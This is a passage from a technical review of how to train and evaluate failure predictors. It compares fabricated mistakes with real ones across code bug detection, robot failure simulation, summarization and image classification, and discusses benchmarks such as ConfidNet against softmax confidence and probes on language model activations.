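Choosing the inserted bugs more carefully helps only partly. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a second model to choose which bugs to insert while the detector learns to find them. With one type of network, this raised recall on real variable misuse bugs from 36% with random insertion to 51%, but precision stayed at about 1%.

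#### Simulated robot failures

Engineers can fabricate a robot failure by changing the movements in a successful demonstration. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) did this in a simulator with seven kinds of failure, such as a gripper that doesn't close, an object that slips, or actions in the wrong order. The simulator checks whether the task still succeeds, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. They used 49,000 examples from 79 tasks to train AHA, a model that takes images of an attempt and outputs whether it succeeded, with an explanation of any failure.

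AHA was right on 70% of examples from new tasks in the same simulator. It got 100% in a second simulator, where the researchers had fabricated failures with the same tool, but 64% on RoboFail, a set of real robot failures. Changing the simulator seems to have mattered less than moving to real failures.

These percentages are hard to interpret, though. LLaVA, the general model that AHA builds on, scored 8%, 2% and 0% on the three sets. If half the attempts in each set had succeeded, always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. So either the sets consist almost entirely of failures or many of LLaVA's answers were unusable. If the sets are almost all failures, a model could score nearly 100% by calling every attempt a failure. Duan and colleagues say that AHA's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

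Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, added failures based on recordings of real robots. They couldn't change a recorded movement, so they changed the instruction, which turns a successful attempt at one task into a failed attempt at another. They also fabricated wrong plans, for example by deleting a step. The table shows the accuracy of their model, Guardian, after training on different sets of fabricated failures:

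| Training failures | Fabricated in simulation | Fabricated from real recordings | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulation only | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

The last three columns show tests with real robots (and, in RoboVQA, some human hands). Training on either source of failures alone raised accuracy by 17 points on failures fabricated the same way, but by no more than one point on failures from the other source. On the real tests, each source alone had mixed effects, while the two together raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage. The combined set was also larger than either source, and they found that accuracy rises with more data, so size may explain some of the gain.

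The UR5-Fail result is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of that test consists of plans, and Pacaud and colleagues fabricated the wrong ones with the same method they had used for training. On the other half, which records what the robot did, Guardian was right 77% of the time, the same as GPT-4o, a general model with no training on these failures. But Guardian beat GPT-4o by 6 points on the recorded attempts in each of the other two tests.

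### Traces of the insertion

Fabricated mistakes can also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the type of error. Suppose the post office's f reads whole addresses, and the engineers fabricate mistakes by changing the town but not the postcode. The town and postcode then don't match, so g can detect the mistake without looking at the envelope. But if f uses the postcode to help it read a smudged town, its real mistakes will usually be towns that match the postcode. A g that had learned only to look for a mismatch would miss these mistakes.

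"Charlton coach Bordeaux" has the same weakness. The phrase looks odd even to someone who hasn't read the article, because Bordeaux is a city. Summarization models usually write plausible sentences, so a detector that relies on oddness will miss many of their mistakes. Traces like this may have contributed to the gap that Goyal and Durrett found between fabricated and real mistakes, but their experiments don't separate the effect of such traces from the effect of different error types.

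One kind of failure in Guardian's training data shows even plainer signs of fabrication. Pacaud and colleagues depict a robot making no progress by replacing the picture taken after the action with the one taken before it. The two pictures are then identical, whereas after a real failed grasp the arm or the object will normally have moved a little. Guardian could learn to look for identical pictures, though no experiment tested whether it did.

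Engineers can remove some traces by making the same changes to correct examples. FactCC's training data includes paraphrases and repeated or missing words in both correct and wrong sentences. He and colleagues include the original version of every function they insert a bug into, so g can't tell buggy functions from correct ones by their length or subject. Engineers can also check for traces by training a copy of g on the outputs alone. If the copy can still pick out the fabricated mistakes but not the real ones, it must be using traces.

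McAleese and colleagues tested whether inserting a bug into code leaves traces by training classifiers to detect which pieces of code had been altered this way. Small classifiers did poorly, so there were probably no obvious traces. Larger ones did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than traces of the insertion.

Matching the kinds of mistake may not be enough either. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into step-by-step solutions and trained language models to detect and correct them. The models hardly improved, even on simple artificial tasks. They were considerably worse at correcting their own errors than inserted ones, even when the inserted errors covered their own well. When a model did detect its mistake, it often repeated it. Correcting a mistake is harder than detecting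 one, so a failure predictor might do better with the same training data, but the result is still evidence against relying on a long list of error types to solve the problem.

### The advantages of knowing the mistake

The best evidence in favour of training on fabricated mistakes comes from McAleese and colleagues. They trained critics, which are language models that describe the problems in an answer instead of scoring it. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the critics learned by reinforcement to write the kind they ranked highly.

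The contractors also had access to a critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The researchers rated the inserted bugs as more severe and harder to find than natural ones. The comparison is uneven because the natural bugs were ones a reviewer had already caught. It still shows that fabrication can supply serious mistakes that would be rare in a random sample of f's output.

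Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agree less about which critique is better when they don't know what is wrong with the code. With an inserted bug, they can check whether the critique mentions it. The inserted bugs may therefore have helped mainly by improving the labels rather than by adding more mistakes.

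The training carried over to natural bugs, where contractors preferred the final critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also helped outside code, when the researchers ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem and a contractor checked it, the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

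But the critic was still biased towards inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. An early version also did not significantly help contractors tell right from wrong solutions to hard programming problems, where ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself. McAleese and colleagues think the critic had too little computation to find these bugs, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve the problems.

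Labels for fabricated mistakes are exact only if engineers can tell which changes make an output wrong. This is difficult in translation because a sentence usually has several good translations. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes a method for making labeled data in which a model writes a translation that keeps the main structure of a human one. A program then aligns the two and marks the words that don't match. The program would mark "departs" as an error if the human translator had written "leaves".

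To fix such labels, a second translation model rechecks the marked words, using the probability it gives each one, and grades how serious each error is. A different model wrote the translation, presumably because a model that makes a mistake from lack of knowledge may also give that mistake a high probability. The method then extends the marks from single words to whole phrases, since human annotators tend to mark errors that way.

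### Adding a few real mistakes

Jingxuan He and colleagues got the best results from fabricated bugs by using them only in the first stage of training. For variable misuse, they first trained their detector on 147,409 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of correct ones. In the second stage, they trained it on 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions, about 190 for each bug. The real bugs came from GitHub commits that fixed them.

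They compared this with four other ways of training, on variable misuse and on wrong operators, such as "<" in place of "<=". The numbers of bugs and warnings in the table follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Training data | Variable misuse: bugs found (of 336) | Variable misuse: warnings | Wrong operator: bugs found (of 491) | Wrong operator: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 119 | 3,470 | 241 | 2,490 |
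| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 266 |
| Both in one stage | 81 | 1,430 | 204 | 1,570 |
| Inserted bugs, then rarer inserted bugs | 21 | 59 | 29 | 108 |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs | 46 | 71 | 216 | 413 |

A programmer using a detector trained only on inserted bugs would have to read about 29 warnings to find one case of variable misuse. After two-stage training, nearly two-thirds of the warnings were right, though the detector found fewer bugs in total. A stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement, because average precision, which measures the whole ranking as AUPR-Error does, was also three to four times as high.

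Neither real nor inserted bugs were enough alone. With only 626 real cases of variable misuse, the detector never raised a warning. Combining both kinds in one training set didn't work well either, because the inserted bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1. The detector in the fourth row was trained in the same two stages and with the same proportion of bugs as the one in the last row, but its second stage used inserted bugs instead of real ones. It found less than half as many cases of variable misuse and about an eighth as many wrong operators. This suggests that the detector learned something from the real bugs besides how rare bugs are.

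Datasets of real bugs also have labelling problems. He and colleagues ran the detector on new code and checked 100 of its warnings about wrong operators. Only 6 were bugs, and 80 were matters of style. Programmers had fixed such style issues on GitHub, so the training data counted them as bugs.

For summaries, training a detector on a modest number of real mistakes worked better than training it on a large fabricated set. Goyal and Durrett trained their detector on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had highlighted the unsupported words. Its balanced accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 51% to 53% after training on 40,000 or more fabricated examples. The highlighting helped, since a detector trained only on whether each whole summary was right reached 65.6%. Goyal and Durrett didn't try training on fabricated mistakes first and real ones afterwards.

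The real mistakes didn't have to come from f. When Goyal and Durrett left out all the summaries by the model they were testing on and trained on those by other XSum models, accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction. But the models all had to summarize in the same style. On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on real XSum mistakes scored only 55.9%, while one trained on fabricated swaps had scored 76.7%.

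## How can one find out which mistakes the predictor misses?

Every error source leaves out some kinds of mistake, and an overall AUROC can hide the result. Suppose the post office tests two failure predictors on 10,000 new digits, 500 of which f misreads. In 470 cases f confuses similar digits, such as a closed 4 and a 9. The other 30 are 7s with a wavy crossbar, a rare subgroup. The engineers set each threshold so that the predictor flags 10% of f's correct predictions (the numbers are invented, and the AUROCs assume bell-shaped scores with equal spread):

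| Failure predictor | Confusions caught | Wavy 7s caught | All mistakes caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 423 of 470 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 85% | 93.7% |
| B | 376 of 470 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 79% | 92.9% |

A does better on both overall measures, but it does no better than chance on misread wavy 7s, which it flags no more often than correct predictions. If letters from a new region raised the share of wavy 7s among f's mistakes to half, A would catch 50% of all mistakes and B 70%. A's AUROC would fall to 73%, while B's would be 90%.

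Real mistakes also cluster in a few common confusions. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that a ten-class image classifier labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, but only 28 cats as birds, its next most common confusion.

AUROC can also be fairly high when the predictor misses most mistakes at the threshold an operator would use. Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-110's top probability had an AUROC of 85% on CIFAR-100, but a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 66% of the mistakes.

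### A test for each cause

To find out what g misses, engineers can measure its detection rate separately for each cause of mistake:

1. Run f on labelled inputs that neither f nor g has trained on, and collect the mistakes.
2. Have people sort the mistakes by cause without seeing g's scores.
3. Choose g's threshold on other data, for example so that it flags 10% of correct predictions.
4. Report the share of mistakes that g catches for each cause, with a margin of error.

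Engineers should first remove label errors, because they aren't f's mistakes. They can define rare subgroups from records such as the writer's region or the type of scanner, preferably before they look at f's results. To check whether a cue misleads f, they can remove it and run f again. If f misreads a digit beside a company logo but reads it correctly without the logo, the logo probably caused the mistake.

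Knowing which cues to suspect is difficult. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, looked at f's most confident mistakes and its least confident correct predictions. f gave two images of raccoons low confidence although the animals' faces were visible, which suggested that it relied on something else, perhaps the background.

Some mistakes will remain hard to sort. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) describes a misclassified skin lesion whose features placed it deep among the benign ones. It could have belonged to a rare subtype or been mislabeled. It's better to report such cases as unclear than to force them into a category.

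The margin of error matters most for the rare kinds of mistake. In the post office's test, the 95% interval for A's detection rate is 87% to 92% on confusions and 3% to 26% on wavy 7s. B's interval on wavy 7s is 42% to 75%, so 30 misread wavy 7s are enough to show that B detects more of them than A. With only five, a predictor that caught none could still have a true detection rate of about 50%.

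Measuring a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 mistakes. If wavy 7s make up 6% of f's mistakes and f misreads 5% of digits, a random sample would need about 32,000 labelled digits to include about 100 misread wavy 7s. Collecting wavy 7s on purpose takes much less work, and it doesn't distort the results as long as the engineers report each kind of mistake separately.

They should also report false alarms within each kind. A g that flags every wavy 7 catches all of f's mistakes on them, but it also sends the clerk every wavy 7 that f read correctly. An AUROC that compares misread wavy 7s only with correctly read ones would expose this. (Objects from unknown classes have no correct predictions, so there the comparison has to be with ordinary inputs.)

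#### Comparing error sources

Engineers can compare error sources by putting the results in a grid, with a row for each source and a column for each kind of test mistake. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) presents results in a similar form for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It trains the probe on statements about city locations, medical indications or word definitions, and tests each version on the other topics as well. However, the probe detects whether a statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is wrong.

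The rows are comparable only if f and the design of g stay the same. Holding data out changes f, so the engineers should train f once without the held-out part and use it in every row. They should also fill the grid twice, once with all the mistakes each source can supply and once with the same number from each. Otherwise they can't tell whether a source did well because of the kind of mistakes it supplied or the number.

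Tuning decisions, including which error source to keep and when to stop training, must not use the test mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that the ranking of mistakes by f's own confidence is easy to overfit while f trains, so when f stops training also affects the result. Tuning on a small separate set can also be unreliable. Jaeger and colleagues had 1,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, which contain about 57 mistakes at their network's accuracy. ConfidNet's results varied so much between epochs that picking the best epoch on this set worked less well than taking the last one.

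The grid also needs a row for f's top probability, the softmax confidence, which requires no examples of mistakes. If g doesn't beat this baseline in a column, training g on its examples didn't help there. The baseline has to be computed with enough numerical precision, because a computer may otherwise round very high probabilities to exactly 1 and lose the order of those predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that a vision transformer's top probability had an AUROC of 85.9% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. A failure predictor with an AUROC of 90% would therefore beat the baseline only if the baseline were computed with 32-bit numbers.

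### What broad comparisons found

Jaeger and colleagues compared a dozen or so confidence scores on six image datasets, with ConfidNet as the main predictor trained on f's mistakes. They tested on three kinds of input: images like the training data, images of known classes that had changed in some way, and images of unknown classes. The changes included 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, as well as new hospitals, new camera sites and unfamiliar varieties of a known class. The table gives AUROC for four of the datasets:

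| Dataset | Top probability, ordinary images | ConfidNet, ordinary images | Change in the images | Top probability, changed images | ConfidNet, changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 94.2% | Corruption | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides) | 89.2% | 95.6% | New hospital | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 93.8% | 93.8% | Unseen varieties | 78.0% | 77.9% |
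| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 89.1% | 70.8% | New camera sites | 90.3% | 77.9% |

ConfidNet beat the top probability on the first two datasets, matched it on the third and did far worse on the fourth. Short training doesn't seem to explain the failure on iWildCam. ConfidNet trained for only eight epochs there, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10, but four epochs were enough for it to do well on CAMELYON-17.

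A good score on ordinary images is also weak evidence of how well the predictor will do on changed ones. On CAMELYON-17, ConfidNet's AUROC fell by 22 points on images from a new hospital, and its lead over the top probability shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4.

The two usually had similar AUROC on unknown classes. When f had trained on CIFAR-10, for example, AUROC on house numbers was 95.8% for the top probability and 96.3% for ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues left f's ordinary mistakes out of this test, so it measured only whether a score separated unknown objects from correct predictions.

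Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they took from the literature consistently beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures, though the table shows that ConfidNet does better on some datasets. Their main measure, the average error among accepted predictions, also depends on f's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it was 7.0% for the top probability and 7.3% for ConfidNet, but ConfidNet was used with a less accurate version of f. With a version as accurate as ConfidNet's, the top probability had an average error of 7.7%, so ConfidNet ranked mistakes better on that dataset.

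#### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, took more care to keep f the same. They compared nine scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound, and looked only at ordinary mistakes. No score, including ConfidNet, consistently beat the top probability. AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but on most of them many mistakes still went undetected at a false alarm rate of 20%.

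The retinal test set had 42,670 images, but the whole ultrasound dataset had only 780. At 74% accuracy, a 20% test split of the ultrasound data would contain about 40 mistakes, too few to divide by cause.

Bungert and colleagues added changed images. They held out certain hospitals, laboratory batches or types of disease during training, then tested on them. The table gives the average error among accepted predictions, so lower is better:

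| Images | Top probability, ordinary | ConfidNet, ordinary | What was new | Top probability, new | ConfidNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 15.1% | Source of the X-rays | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| Skin lesions | 0.54% | 0.58% | Lesion subtypes | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 21.9% | Laboratory batches | 32.4% | 61.9% |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 5.8% | Nodule types | 12.1% | 15.7% |

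The lung nodules are the clearest example of a hidden weakness. ConfidNet did better than the top probability on ordinary nodules but worse on the types missing from training, which were spiky nodules and those with low texture ratings. Someone who tested only on ordinary nodules would have picked ConfidNet. For skin lesions, both scores had an average error of about half a percent on ordinary images and about 50% on new subtypes.

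Even these averages hide some reversals in how the scores rank. Bungert and colleagues found that one score beat all the others on new skin images from a clinic in New York but did poorly on those from a clinic in Barcelona. Columns such as "new hospital" may therefore need splitting too.

#### Newer scores

Softmax confidence is still the usual baseline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) says that more elaborate scores have rarely beaten it in careful evaluations. In *ShiftGuard*, adding the distance between an image's features and the training data to f's confidence made mistakes harder to detect.

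Shin and Kim report a more favourable result for features. Some changes in f's features don't alter the top probability, so it misses some unusual images. They argue that most feature-based scores don't help because they measure class separation, which the top probability already reflects. Their method, CANARY, measures how typical an image is of its predicted class, using the part of the image's features that falls outside the main pattern of the training data.

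CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of the top softmax probability in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set. Its gains were largest on natural changes, such as unusual photographs of familiar objects, and where the top probability did badly. Shin and Kim chose all its settings on data like the training data, so it didn't need examples of the new mistakes. CANARY is a stronger baseline than the top probability alone, and a g trained on collected mistakes should have to beat both.

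### Language models on new tasks

For language models, the usual test is to train a probe on one set of questions and use it on another. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, and they also worked on other sets of factual questions. They were better predictors than the model's own stated confidence. The models came from three families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

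Transferring a probe from facts to mathematics is harder. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred fairly well to new datasets in the same field, but not consistently to a different field. One explanation, from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), is that probes trained on different tasks relied on largely different features. Combining several probes didn't solve the problem.

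*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more positive results. Its probes were trained on true and false factual statements, and the false ones resemble fabricated mistakes. The probes also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries, and they could filter out some of a model's own wrong answers. These results mostly concern factual knowledge, so they don't contradict the failure on mathematics.

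*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) is the study closest to a full grid. It keeps each probe's design fixed and compares training on the test dataset's own distribution, on other datasets of the same kind, and on a different task. Probes that did well on familiar data mostly did not generalize. For one probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a ranking score that is 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order fell from 0.68 on familiar data to between 0.31 and 0.55 on unfamiliar data.

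The study also varies the rule for judging whether an answer is correct, which changes the positive examples without changing the questions or answers. For long answers, probes trained with an automatic measure of agreement between texts did little better than chance on unfamiliar data. The probes seemed much more robust when another language model marked the answers in both training and testing. Part of that robustness may come from the probes learning the marking model's tendencies, so the test labels should come from a more reliable source, such as people.

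### Which cells have results

The image benchmarks fill only one row besides the reference line because they use ConfidNet in its original form, trained on f's own training set. They cover ordinary mistakes, corruptions, unfamiliar varieties and unknown classes. None of them sorts ordinary mistakes by cause, so they have no separate results for confusable classes or misleading cues. Their unfamiliar varieties are an extreme form of rare subgroup, with no training examples instead of a few.

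None of these benchmarks varies the error source while keeping the predictor fixed. Corbière and colleagues, Besnier and colleagues, and Goyal and Durrett did this in smaller experiments, but each compared only a few sources, usually on one or two kinds of test mistake. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* covers more combinations, but it varies the dataset the mistakes come from, not the procedure for collecting them.

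A small grid would be useful as a start. Engineers could train one g on in-sample errors and another on out-of-fold errors, then compare both with f's top probability on 100 mistakes from each of the five causes. They would need to sort at least 500 mistakes by cause, fewer than the 676 that the ImageNet panel reviewed, but they would have to search for the rarer kinds.
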